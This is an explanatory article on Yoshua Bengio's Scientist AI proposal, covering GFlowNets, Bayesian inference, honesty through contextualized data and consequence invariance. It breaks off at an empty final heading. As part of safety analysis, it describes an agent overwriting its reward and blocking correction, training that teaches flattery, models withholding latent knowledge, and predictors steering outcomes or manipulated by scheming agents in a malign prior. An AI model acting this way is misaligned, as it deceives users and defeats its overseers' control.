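# Yoshua Bengio's GFlowNets and Scientist AI: the case for a safe Bayesian predictor

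## The proposal, Bayesian inference and GFlowNets

Scientist AI is a proposed AI system that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a 2018 Turing Award winner, sketched the idea in a May 2023 blog post, *AI Scientists*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gave the system its name and a research plan, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) restated the idea as a formal safety argument. The system's core is the Predictor, a neural network that takes in some statements and gives the probability that a further statement is true. Ordinary, inspectable code around it, called the scaffold, determines how that probability is used. The system could help human scientists or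 serve as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the estimated risk of harm passes a threshold.

The proposal responds to a worry about how developers train today's leading models. A model first learns to imitate human text, then goes through reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error process that makes high-scoring behavior more likely. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio argued that either stage may give a system goals that nobody chose. People pursuing goals wrote the text, so a model may pick up those goals by imitating it. Human raters often score flattery above truth, so training on their approval teaches flattery. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so a capable system that pursues goals has reason to do both even if no developer asked for it. Bengio offers these as hypotheses about recent incidents.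 The 2025 paper takes this reasoning to an extreme case, an agent that maximizes long-run reward and can reach the computer that stores the reward. It argues that such an agent does best by overwriting the reward and then making sure that nobody can change it back.

The case for building Scientist AI instead comes down to four premises:

1. A neural network can learn the posterior, that is, the probabilities of the possible explanations after Bayes' rule has taken the evidence into account.
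2. A predictor trained in this way is honest: it reports its approximation of the posterior, whatever the answer will bring about.
3. Such a predictor has no goals.
4. Somebody can build it in time to matter.

These claims can fail separately. A network might learn an excellent posterior over what people write and still be a poor guide to what is true, and an honest predictor could arrive decades too late to protect anyone. The claim that a network can learn a posterior has the longest history and the most mathematics behind it.

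### Bayes' rule and what it costs

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a theory in the light of some data:

P(theory | data) = P(theory) × P(data | theory) / P(data)

The prior, P(theory), is the theory's probability before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood, P(data | theory), is how probable the data would be if the theory were true. The denominator is the sum of prior times likelihood over every possible theory, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

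Suppose someone finds the lawn wet in the morning. Out of a hundred mornings, it rains on 6 with the sprinkler off, the sprinkler runs on 4 without rain, and both happen on 1. Rain always wets the lawn, but the sprinkler's valve sticks, so it wets the lawn only three times in four. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives scores, in mornings per hundred, of 6 for rain alone, 3 for the sprinkler alone and 1 for both. The lawn stays dry on the other 89 mornings, so they add nothing to the scores. Dividing each score by their sum, 10, gives a posterior of 0.6 for rain alone, 0.3 for the sprinkler alone and 0.1 for both.

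Scientific theories have no such record of past cases to supply a prior, so in the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues base it on simplicity. The prior shrinks exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down. If each bit halves the prior, a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight and must fit the data better to catch up. The researchers leave open which language to write the theories in.

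The arithmetic is easy with three explanations, but the sum in the denominator becomes hard to compute as the number of explanations grows. An explanation of anything interesting specifies many latent variables, which are unobserved facts that must be inferred. Thirty yes-or-no latent variables allow more than a billion combinations, and each additional one doubles the count. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem with wet grass. The probability of wet grass when it rains is easy to state, but the probability of rain when the grass is wet is much harder, because that calculation has to account for snow, sleet, sprinklers and any other causes the question doesn't mention.

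The classical way to avoid computing the sum is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that move from one candidate explanation to a neighboring one and spend more time where the scores are high. They need only ratios of scores, so they never compute the total. But they must start again for every question, and if a wide stretch of bad explanations separates two good ones, crossing it may take impractically long. In amortized inference, developers instead train a network once, which takes a lot of computation, and afterwards it answers each question quickly, though still approximately. *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, a 2023 post by Bengio and Hu, compares this to a scientist who spends two decades in school and then solves hard problems fast.

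Bengio and Hu also wanted to separate knowledge from the skill of using it. Go, for example, has few rules, but playing it well takes a very large network. They proposed keeping the rules in a compact world model and training a separate, large inference machine to draw conclusions from it. Current language models combine the two. One practical advantage of separating them is that queries to the world model can supply endless training examples for the inference machine.

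About two months later, Bengio called the network that generates theories the "AI Scientist". He called the one that answers questions the "AI Agent", because anyone could ask it how to achieve a goal and then act on the answer. He thought the theory generator was the safer of the two. By 2025 both halves belonged to Scientist AI, and the 2026 argument centers on the Predictor, the question-answering half. The later papers therefore have to establish the safety of the component that the 2023 post called an agent.

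Rain is clearly the best explanation, but someone who commits to it will conclude that the sprinkler didn't run, while averaging over the posterior gives a probability of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 that it did. This difference matters more when the question is whether an action will kill someone. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, ordinary training gives the same score to a network that splits its belief between them and one that puts all its belief on the harmless explanation, even though the second is confidently wrong in about half of such cases. Bengio's 2023 post proposed rejecting any action whose averaged probability of major harm exceeds a tiny threshold chosen by people, but this rule is only as good as the set of explanations being averaged.

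### How a GFlowNet samples explanations

The tool Bengio's group built for this job came out of drug discovery. In *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) wanted to propose batches of molecules for laboratory tests. (The first Bengio here is Emmanuel; Yoshua is the last author.) They had a fast computer estimate of each molecule's quality, but it was unreliable, so a batch of near-copies of the top scorer would have wasted tests. They wanted a varied batch instead, with each molecule generated with probability proportional to its score. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a network trained to generate candidates this way.

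A GFlowNet builds an object piece by piece. A *state* is a partly built object, the first of which is empty, and an *action* adds a piece or stops. The states form a graph without loops, in which several routes may lead to the same object. For example, a chemist can attach the same fragments in different orders. A route from the empty state to a finished object is a *trajectory*. Every finished object x has a positive score R(x), called its *reward*. The aim is to produce x with probability R(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of the rewards of all finished objects.

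The method pictures probability as water. An amount Z enters at the empty state and runs along the edges of the graph, and exactly R(x) has to drain out at each finished object x. Write F(s→s′) for the flow along the edge from s to s′, and F(s) for the total passing through s. *Flow matching* is the requirement that the water entering each state equals the water leaving it, counting what drains out. Two policies follow from the flows:

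- The *forward policy* P_F(s′|s) = F(s→s′)/F(s) is the share of the water at s that moves on to s′. The network follows this policy when it builds an object.
- The *backward policy* P_B(s|s′) = F(s→s′)/F(s′) is the share of the water at s′ that arrived by way of s.

If the flows match everywhere, a short induction proves that the sampling is correct. The empty state is visited with probability 1, which is Z/Z. If each parent of a state is visited with probability equal to its flow divided by Z, then so is the state itself, because the sampler moves from a parent to its children in proportion to the flows between them. At the exits, the flow is R(x), so x is sampled with probability R(x)/Z however many routes lead to it.

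In the lawn example, the network starts from the empty explanation and adds either "rain" or "sprinkler". It can then stop, or add the other cause to reach "both", where it must stop. Two routes lead to "both", and a uniform backward policy assigns each route half of that state's flow of 1. The flow through the rain state is therefore 6 + 0.5 = 6.5, and the flow through the sprinkler state is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. The total is 10, so the network adds rain first with probability 0.65 and sprinkler first with probability 0.35. It stops after rain with probability 6/6.5, or 12/13, and after sprinkler with probability 3/3.5, or 6/7.

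| Trajectory | Probability of following it | Z × forward probabilities | Reward × backward probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain, stop | 0.65 × 12/13 = 0.60 | 6 | 6 × 1 = 6 |
| sprinkler, stop | 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.30 | 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| rain, then sprinkler | 0.65 × 1/13 = 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 × ½ = 0.5 |
| sprinkler, then rain | 0.35 × 1/7 = 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 × ½ = 0.5 |

The last two rows end in the same answer, "both", so their probabilities add up, and the sampler gives the three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which is the posterior. A system that maximized the reward would answer "rain" every time. It would get a reward of 6 per answer, compared with the sampler's average of 4.6, but its users would never learn that the sprinkler was a possible explanation.

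In a real problem nobody can write the flows down, so a network has to learn them. The 2021 paper trained on flow matching directly, penalizing at each state the squared difference between the logarithm of the inflow and that of the outflow. The logarithms help because flows near the start of a long construction are exponentially larger than those near the end. But the penalty is local, and news of a good reward creeps back along the trajectory slowly. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, replaced it with a condition on the whole trajectory from the empty state s₀ to the finished object sₙ = x:

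Z × P_F(s₁|s₀) × … × P_F(sₙ|sₙ₋₁) = R(x) × P_B(s₀|s₁) × … × P_B(sₙ₋₁|sₙ)

The two right-hand columns of the table are the two sides of this equation. For training, the loss on a trajectory is the squared logarithm of their ratio:

loss = ( log [ Z × product of P_F / ( R(x) × product of P_B ) ] )²

The network learns Z along with the forward policy, and it can learn the backward policy too or leave it fixed. Each round of training samples a trajectory, computes the loss and adjusts the network to reduce it. If a partly trained network chose rain first only half the time, with everything else correct, the left side for "rain, stop" would be 10 × 0.5 × 12/13 = 4.6 and the right side would be 6. The loss would be about 0.07, and the adjustment would raise the probability of choosing rain first. Whitammer and colleagues proved that if the loss is zero on every complete trajectory, the network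 samples exactly in proportion to the reward.

The method works whatever the reward represents, so a method for proposing molecules could become a method for inference. Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *GFlowNet Foundations* that if R(x) is an explanation's prior times its likelihood, the network samples from the Bayesian posterior, because the posterior is proportional to that product. The intractable sum becomes Z, a single number that the network estimates during training without listing the explanations. They also defined conditional GFlowNets, which estimate sums over all the ways to complete a partial description. For example, answering a question about the sprinkler that does not mention rain requires summing over the possibilities for rain.

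In *AI Scientists*, Bengio wrote that larger networks trained for longer are guaranteed to converge on the Bayesian answers. The theorem is correct, but it supports the first premise only if the loss is zero on *every* trajectory, and a network is trained only on the trajectories it samples. In the lawn example, suppose a network always begins with rain and has settled on Z = 6.5. After rain it stops with probability 12/13, as before. The two trajectories it follows balance exactly, 6 against 6 and 0.5 against 0.5, so its loss on them is zero. Yet it gives the sprinkler a probability of 1/13, about 0.08, when the correct figure is 0.4.

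The standard protection is to train on trajectories from a policy that explores more than the network's own, which the loss allows, so that every trajectory has some chance of being sampled. This works for four trajectories, but the 2025 paper acknowledges that no one can visit every point in a space of scientific theories, and compares the search to looking for all the world's mountains blind, with only an altimeter. It suggests giving the network at least every theory that human scientists have already proposed. The network then has to predict where unvisited peaks are from the pattern of those it has found. *GFlowNet Foundations* says that without such a pattern, training would be as intractable as MCMC. The right answer is provably the unique target of training, but there is no proof that training reaches it. Experiments have to show how close it comes, and those so far have used networks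 much smaller than frontier models.

### The equivalence with reinforcement learning

A GFlowNet takes actions and receives a reward at the end, which resembles reinforcement learning. For some years the researchers who developed it regarded the resemblance as mostly superficial. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, and in the lawn example that policy always chooses rain. A variant called entropy-regularized (or maximum-entropy) reinforcement learning adds a bonus for keeping choices random. The 2021 paper had shown that this variant samples correctly when exactly one route leads to each object. Otherwise, it wrongly weights each object by its number of routes. With the logarithm of the score as its reward, it would treat the lawn's scores as 6, 3 and 2, and give "both" a probability of 0.18 instead of the posterior's 0.10. Large molecules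 can be assembled in an enormous number of orders, and for them the error grows exponentially. *GFlowNet Foundations* concluded that the equivalence holds only for graphs with one route per object.

Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023) refuted this in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*. Their construction fixes a backward policy and rewards the agent with log P_B(s|s′) for each step from s to s′, then log R(x) on finishing. With the entropy bonus at weight 1, the optimal policy is exactly the GFlowNet's forward policy. In the lawn example, this subtracts log 2 from the agent's reward when it steps into "both", which cancels the advantage of having two routes. An agent that always answers rain then gets log 6, about 1.79, and no entropy bonus. The posterior sampler gets less reward on average, about 1.34, but its entropy bonus of 0.97 brings the total to 2.30, or log 10,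 which is the highest any policy can reach. So the GFlowNet that samples the posterior does maximize reward, if the reward is suitably adjusted.

The correspondence extends to training. Tiapkin and colleagues showed that when a network trains on its own trajectories, the average trajectory-balance update points in the same direction as the policy gradient, a standard reinforcement-learning update. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, generalized the result in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024). In their version, the reward correction can fall anywhere along the trajectory as long as it adds up correctly, and trajectory balance matches an existing algorithm called Path Consistency Learning. They describe the two fields as "one and the same, up to a correction of the reward function". The 2023 proof requires a fixed backward policy,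 so it does not cover the many GFlowNets that learn theirs. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) links GFlowNets to ordinary reinforcement learning, without the entropy bonus, by computing the expected reward of an agent that acts at random.

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers and research organization, Bengio described the Predictor as "not trained by reinforcement learning". This fits the design if it means that the Predictor isn't trained on outcomes in the world or on human approval. As a statement about algorithms, it would be too strong for any predictor trained with a GFlowNet loss because, by the theorems, training with that loss is a form of reinforcement learning. The 2025 paper is more precise. It likens the Bayesian approach to matching a reward with entropy regularization rather than maximizing it.

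The proposal differs from training on human approval or task success in what the reward measures. Human approval depends on the reader, so an answer can raise it by flattery, and success at a task depends on the state of the world, so an action can secure it by cheating. The proposal's reward is prior times likelihood, which depends on an explanation and a fixed body of data, not on how the explanation affects whoever reads it. The 2026 paper makes this independence a formal requirement on training, called consequence invariance.

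The safety of the scheme therefore depends heavily on whoever defines the score. Much of the available data is text people wrote, some of it false, so the likelihood has to treat "someone claimed X" differently from "X is true". The later papers build this distinction into the training data and call it contextualization. A GFlowNet does not supply it by itself. If the same network is given approval ratings as its reward, it will learn, with the same guarantees, to produce flattering answers in proportion to how much people like them.

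## Why the predictor is meant to be honest

An honest predictor needs more than Bayes' rule, because a posterior over what people write reproduces their lies and mistakes. Developers have to prepare the training data so that the posterior covers what is true as well as what people say, and users have to phrase their questions to ask what is true.

### From world model to Predictor and Explainer

In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues kept the division between world model and inference machine that Bengio and Hu had proposed in 2023. In the 2025 design, the world model generates theories, written as statements about causes and effects, in proportion to their posterior probability. The inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and gives the answer's probability, averaged over those theories. The researchers proposed using GFlowNets to sample theories, train the inference machine,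 find short explanations for hard questions and choose informative experiments.

The 2026 papers divide these jobs differently. The Predictor does the inference machine's work. The Explainer replaces the world model but has a smaller role. It proposes unobserved statements that might explain a query, and the Predictor decides how probable they are. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, calls the Predictor the estimator and the Explainer the generator, and compares them to a trusted verifier checking an untrusted prover's arguments. The generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as the estimator judges them neutrally, so only the estimator has to be honest.

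Little remains of GFlowNets in the 2026 formal paper. It requires only that training minimize a loss J that is never negative and has the posterior as its sole minimum:

J(Q) = 0 if and only if Q(y | x) = Pₙ(y | x) for every query (x, y)

Here Q is the Predictor, y is the statement in question, x is the set of statements taken as given, and Pₙ is the posterior after n records of data. A GFlowNet loss could be used here, but so could any other loss with the same property, and the researchers don't commit to one. They cite a 2022 GFlowNet paper on sampling causal graphs as an early implementation, and a 2024 one on chains of thought as an analogy for the Explainer. If GFlowNets did not scale, the argument for honesty would still hold, but someone would have to find another way to train the Predictor.

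### From "someone wrote X" to "X is true"

The first step, contextualization, puts every training record into one of two forms. A *factual observation* records a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement. A *communication act* records that a named source said something, along with the venue and date. Anything doubtful is recorded as a communication act. In a November talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) called this process the "truthification pipeline" and treated even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts. The 2026 paper gives the example of the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, which claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The claim is false, but it is true that the FAQ made it in 2025. After contextualization, every record should be true, even if it records a lie.

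The sorting has to be strict because a Bayesian gives probability 1 to whatever it treats as observed, and no later evidence can lower it. A falsehood mistakenly recorded as a fact therefore can't be corrected, whereas the system can still reject a false claim recorded as a communication act if it finds a better explanation. Bengio and colleagues expect sorting errors to be rare and would handle them by checking data quality and having the system abstain when it is unsure. The labels also give some protection against attackers who plant false text online, since a planted sentence is only evidence that some website published it. They don't protect against an attacker who corrupts the sorting itself.

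Sorting alone would leave the Predictor with very few facts to learn from. For most subjects the data contain only claims, and a network could learn who says what about history without estimating whether any of it happened. The 2026 design therefore also requires the Explainer to include "X is true" among the latent variables that might explain a record whenever that record reports that someone asserted X. The Predictor must then assign X a probability, which training adjusts according to how well "X is true" helps explain the data.

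Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with text asserting that the Earth is flat. In ordinary training, every copy would make a model more likely to repeat the claim. With contextualized data, the model learns about the people who write the copies. How well this works depends on the explanation the Predictor finds. Suppose measurements put the odds against a flat Earth at a million to one, and each of 200 posts is 1.1 times as likely to appear if the Earth is flat as if it is round. If the Predictor treats the posts as independent, they multiply the odds of a flat Earth by 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, and it concludes that the Earth is flat. But a group whose members repeat one another would write the same posts whether the Earth was flat or round. Once the Predictor accounts for this, the 200 posts count for little more than one. The labels make this explanation available,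 but the Predictor still has to find it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he expects it to, because the training objective favors whatever best explains all the data together.

The wet lawn shows what the Explainer contributes. Suppose someone asks whether the sprinkler ran, and the Explainer proposes "it rained" as a relevant unobserved statement. The Predictor gives rain a probability of 0.7. It gives the sprinkler a probability of 1/7 if it rained, and 1 if it didn't, since something wet the lawn. Averaging over the two cases gives the same answer as the full posterior:

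0.7 × 1/7 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.4

Real questions involve too many combinations of truth values to go through, so the system takes a few statements proposed by the Explainer, draws their truth values from the Predictor's probabilities, works out the answer, and averages over many draws. If the Predictor's probabilities were exact, any choice of statements would give the same average over enough draws, so a bad Explainer would only waste computing time. But a trained network's probabilities are approximate, and an Explainer that kept proposing statements to which the Predictor assigns wrong probabilities could still bias the answer.

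Finally, the user has to ask about the world, not about what someone would say. If the query is "The Earth is flat," the Predictor should give the probability that the claim is true. But "A member of the Flat Earth Society would write that the Earth is flat" is a query about someone's behavior, so an honest answer is a probability close to 1. Bengio said in his talk that the Predictor does what a language model does when it is asked this second kind of question.

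### What honesty guarantees

An honest Predictor can be wrong. A physician in 1850 who sincerely reported that bad air causes cholera was honest but incorrect. Someone can also be correct without being honest, like a flatterer who agrees with a client who happens to be right. Calibration differs from both honesty and correctness. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a city where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated and almost useless. Bengio and colleagues include calibration in their explanation of "honest", but they also allow that the posterior may be mistaken, and a Predictor that faithfully reports a mistaken posterior may be badly calibrated.

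A Predictor shows *epistemic caution* if it rarely gives a near-certain answer when the posterior probability is not close to 0 or 1. The definition has an adjustable tolerance, ρ. With ρ = 0.1, a violation is an answer above 0.95 where the posterior is below 0.90, or an answer below 0.05 where the posterior is above 0.10. In their main result on accuracy, the researchers prove that with enough computing power, violations occur on a vanishingly small share of the questions the system receives.

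Every violation at this tolerance involves a gap of more than 0.05 between the Predictor and the posterior. The paper assumes that the share of questions with a gap that large shrinks to zero as training continues, so the share of violations must also shrink to zero. The proof is valid but depends almost entirely on this assumption, and nobody has proved that any training method converges in this way at the scale required. The result also covers only typical questions. The Predictor may still make confident errors on rare questions, and someone looking for its mistakes would ask those.

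Most questions about harm have no certain answer, so Bengio proposed asking about the probability instead. Whether a bridge will collapse next year is uncertain, but the statement "the posterior probability of collapse is between 0.91 and 0.95" is definitely true or false, given the prior and the data. If the Predictor is never off by more than 0.02 and it outputs 0.93, the statement is true. The 2026 paper leaves measuring the Predictor's actual error to future work.

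The paper reserves the words "theorem" and "proposition" for results that follow strictly from its definitions and requirements. The main steps toward an honest and accurate Predictor divide up like this:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The posterior is the only point of zero loss | Required of the training method |
| The Predictor comes close to the posterior on nearly all questions it receives | Assumed |
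| Confidence that the posterior doesn't share becomes rare | Proved, if the Predictor converges as assumed |
| The best theories explain claims through facts about the world | Assumed, with an informal argument |
| Statements in factual form keep their intended meaning | Assumed, with an informal argument |
| At least one candidate theory is correct | Required |
| The data eventually reveal all that observation could reveal about the correct theory | Required |

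### Whether "X is true" keeps its meaning

In mathematics, proofs and program outputs provide plenty of factual records. The Predictor's data about politics or people's intentions consists almost entirely of claims, so "X is true" might come to mean something else that fits those claims, such as "well-informed people would agree that X". The two meanings give different answers when the experts are wrong, which is when an independent judgment would be most useful.

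Bengio and colleagues argue that truth is the simpler explanation of the data. If a chemical compound has a certain property, that one fact explains laboratory readings, papers in several languages and the agreement among researchers who never met. A network that gave the statement of that fact some other meaning would need a more complicated explanation for the same records, and would eventually contradict some of them. Bengio and colleagues also expect the ordinary meaning to carry over to statements the network has never seen, because people build new sentences from familiar words.

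This argument is persuasive for compounds, because measurements can distinguish truth from consensus. It is less persuasive for a dead statesman's motives, which no instrument recorded. The researchers call these steps premises that need empirical support and suggest tests, such as asking about the same claim in factual and in reported form, or checking that the answer survives paraphrase and translation. When a listener at the November 2025 talk asked which part of the program might be hard, Bengio named this one. He couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of the latent variables would drift, and he suggested comparing it with the meaning the same words have in a normal language model. That comparison would catch a large change in meaning, but it would be much less likely to catch a drift from truth to consensus, because the language model also learned from what people say.

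Some sentences may have no truth value for the Predictor to estimate. Contextualization turns "Red is the best color" into a record of what someone said. It can do the same for "torture is wrong", which requires no position in moral philosophy. The accuracy argument covers only claims that are definitely true or false, and the researchers do not guarantee that the Predictor would arrive at moral truths.

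Even if the words keep their meaning, the Predictor's answers may not reflect all the information it has learned. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is how to get a model to report the information it holds internally when its training examples show only what people observe or say. Such a model might predict internally that a machine is about to fail but still report that it is working properly, because its supervisors would have concluded that themselves.

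Scientist AI eases the problem by expressing its latent variables in ordinary language, so a user can state a suspected fact and ask how probable it is. In the original puzzle, the knowledge is an unlabeled pattern inside the network, and nobody knows where to look for it. When the Predictor reasons through the Explainer, it also has to rely on stated reasons, and training penalizes reasons whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other. But a network may hold knowledge that no sentence expresses, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partly met the challenge.

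Bengio argued in his talk that a partial solution is enough for safety. With enough data and computing power, he said, the Predictor may fail to reveal something it could deduce, but people can trust it when it is confident. A guardrail can then block any action whose safety is uncertain. This works only if the posterior is reliable, because an honest Predictor will be confidently wrong whenever the posterior is.

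### When the posterior itself is wrong

Suppose a neighbor watered the lawn with a hose, but the candidate explanations include only rain and the sprinkler. The posterior still splits all the probability between those two, and further training only brings the Predictor closer to the wrong answer. The 2026 paper excludes this case by requiring that at least one candidate theory be correct. To justify the requirement, the researchers let theories be computer programs of any length, which can express every known scientific model. The true theory is then among the candidates, but if it is long, the simplicity prior gives it so little weight that identifying it may take far more data than anyone has.

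Limited computing power also changes how much weight the system gives each theory. Bengio and colleagues explained in 2025 that if a theory's consequences take a lot of computation to work out, the network can only approximate them, so the theory will seem to fit the data worse than it does. They see this as an advantage because it leads the system to use chemistry for large molecules, where quantum mechanics would be far too slow. But the system may also reject a true theory because it is hard to compute.

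Gaps in the data can lead to wrong predictions even if the prior and the list of theories are good. If no record distinguishes a harmless drug from one that causes cancer after thirty years, the choice between the two theories depends only on the prior, which may favor the harmless one because it is simpler. Bengio and colleagues state that their theorems don't settle whether the data are sufficient for the posterior to reflect the hazards that matter. They also set aside the possibility that someone has selected the data to steer the posterior.

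A stranger worry comes from a 2016 blog post by Christiano about the *universal prior*, which considers every possible computer program and gives shorter ones more weight. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) later developed the argument. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent life may evolve in a few of them. These beings might work out that people elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions, and try to influence those decisions through their own universe's output. They would reproduce the observed data until their program had gained weight in the posterior, then change the prediction when it mattered. Their program could compete with an accurate description of our world because that description must use many bits to specify where in the universe the data come from, while the simulated agents can work out the location by asking which data would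 be worth influencing. The argument is still disputed, for example in the post *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues gave two replies to the threat of theories that contain scheming agents, while calling for more research on it. They argued that hidden goals make a theory longer, which lowers its prior, and that scheming uses computation that could have gone to prediction, so the theory fits the data worse. The reply about length doesn't cover Christiano's case, in which the agents evolve from the short laws of their universe and so add nothing to the theory's length. The reply about computation is stronger, since the universal prior ignores how much computation a program needs, whereas no real network could simulate a universe for long enough to produce life. But it doesn't exclude programs that contain scheming agents and need less computation,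 and nobody has shown how little such a program could need.

The 2026 paper adds that a posterior can contain a model of a malicious agent without being a malicious agent itself. If that model gained weight, the estimated risk of harm would rise, making a guardrail more cautious, and questions about the Predictor's explanations would expose the model. This works for a theory that correctly predicts what the agent will do to us, such as one about a saboteur in our own world. In Christiano's scenario, the agents inside the theory attack through a false prediction, giving harm a low probability because they want people to go ahead. A Predictor that faithfully reported such a posterior would meet the definition of honesty and still mislead everyone who relied on it.

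The paper also requires every mechanism that governs a future event to govern some past event. The researchers introduced this requirement to express the idea that causal laws don't change over time, but it may also help here. It prevents a theory from including a new law that first applies when lying becomes advantageous. A theory could still contain a single law under which the agents behave well until the stakes are high enough.

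## Why the predictor is meant to have no goals, and how far the proofs go

Even an honest answer can change the world. If a trusted system announces that a bank will probably fail, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and cause the failure. The Predictor can have such effects and still have no goals, as long as the effects play no part in determining its answer. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, compared the Predictor to a weather model that doesn't care what the weather is. But the Predictor's case is harder because people, unlike the weather, react to forecasts.

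### What counts as a goal

Fornasiere and colleagues describe agency as resting on three properties, each a matter of degree:

- *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
- *Goal-directedness* is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it because it prefers winning to losing.
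- *Intelligence* is the ability to gain knowledge and reason with it.

They argue that removing any one of these greatly reduces the danger, and they want to keep the intelligence while limiting the other two. Limiting affordances gives less protection than it might seem to. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, pointed out that even an AI sealed in a perfect box affects the world through its answers, and might persuade someone to let it out. Safety therefore depends mostly on the absence of goals.

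In a LessWrong discussion of the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, the commenter Raymond D objected that the line between having goals and lacking them is too sharp. Raymond D gave the example of a network trained only to classify chess moves by quality, which would become a chess player as soon as people called its outputs "moves". Another commenter replied that how developers train a system matters, not how people use it. LawZero's formal definition also concerns training.

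### Consequence invariance

The 2026 paper's informal rule is that training must never reward, penalize or select a Predictor for what its answers cause, or for what anyone expects or wants them to cause. For example, developers must not release several versions of the network and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often, because that version may have succeeded by influencing events. They may record what happened after a release, but only as ordinary data for a later training run.

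The formal version uses symmetry. Suppose a fair coin toss tomorrow will decide which of two evenly matched companies wins a contract. Swapping the companies' fortunes in every possible future leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. Write σ for any swap of this kind, and σQ for the mirror-image Predictor, which answers each question as Q would answer the swapped question. The training loss J is *consequence-invariant* if

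J(σQ) = J(Q) for every such σ

A loss that favored Q because its answers helped the first company would penalize σQ for helping the second, which would break the rule. The posterior has the same symmetry because it depends only on the prior and the data, and the swap changes neither. This neutrality is relative to the prior, so a prior that favored one company would carry that preference into the posterior.

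An untrained network makes lopsided errors and will almost certainly lack the symmetry, so Bengio and colleagues require only that each training step treat a Predictor and its mirror image alike. Training that meets this condition favors neither company, but it could still by chance produce a Predictor that favors one of them.

### Predictions that make themselves true

Suppose a bank fails with probability 10% if the published forecast of failure is below 50%, and with probability 99% otherwise. Announcing either 10% or 99% would be accurate. But a system scored on the accuracy of its published forecasts does better by announcing 99%, because a near-certain event is easier to predict. Its average logarithmic loss is 0.06, compared with 0.33 for announcing 10%. It would learn to cause bank runs even though its developers asked only for accuracy.

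In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested that the system predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. This removes the incentive, but a guardrail has to predict what releasing an answer would do in the real world. The 2026 design therefore treats a released answer as an *intervention*, a change that someone makes to the world from outside. Training questions take the form "If the released answer were q, how probable would the event be?", for many values of q. The correct response for the bank is 10% for any q below 50% and 99% for any q of 50% or more. Training never rewards the Predictor for the q that people eventually release.

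The scaffold then looks for an answer that remains correct after its own release:

q = Q(y | x, do(released answer = q))

The "do" marks an intervention. For the bank, the scaffold finds both 10% and 99% and chooses between them by an explicit rule, such as preferring the answer with less expected harm. Somebody still has to choose between the two futures, but the choice is now in code that people can read and audit. If no answer is consistent with its own effects, the scaffold can pick the one that comes closest.

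Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating such hypothetical questions accurately an open problem. The training data contain no record of what would have followed from answers that nobody released. Bengio and colleagues propose setting up small artificial cases in which predictions affect outcomes, and adding the results to the data. The approach borrows from earlier work on question-answering "oracles", but that work was about containing a system that already had goals. Armstrong and O'Rorke assumed an oracle whose goal was to escape, and one of their designs let it choose only from a short list of answers believed to be safe. LawZero instead hopes to train a system that never forms such a goal.

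### What the symmetry rules out

Bengio and colleagues illustrate consequence invariance with a marker that moves along a number line, one step left or right at a time. The probability of a step to the right equals the Predictor's forecast, limited to between 1/4 and 3/4. Any forecast in that range is accurate, so accuracy alone can't prevent the Predictor from steering the marker. It could drive the marker toward +10 by forecasting 3/4 when the marker is below 10 and 1/4 when it is above.

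Swapping left and right preserves the prior in this example, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must satisfy

Q(right | z) + Q(right | −z) = 1

at every position z. The Predictor that steers toward +10 forecasts 3/4 at both 5 and −5, which add up to 1.5, so the symmetry rules it out. A Predictor that steers toward 0 forecasts 1/4 at 5 and 3/4 at −5. These add up to 1, and the symmetry permits it. The researchers acknowledge this gap: the property gives no protection against steering toward a point that the symmetry leaves in place.

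In a second version, the marker moves around a circle from a random starting point. No position is special, so a consequence-invariant Predictor can't steer toward any of them. Real harms may lack this symmetry. Human extinction, for example, has no obvious symmetric counterpart. The protection depends on how many equally probable alternatives to a harmful outcome the system's queries can describe, and the researchers don't analyze this.

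### The guardrail and the 2024 bound

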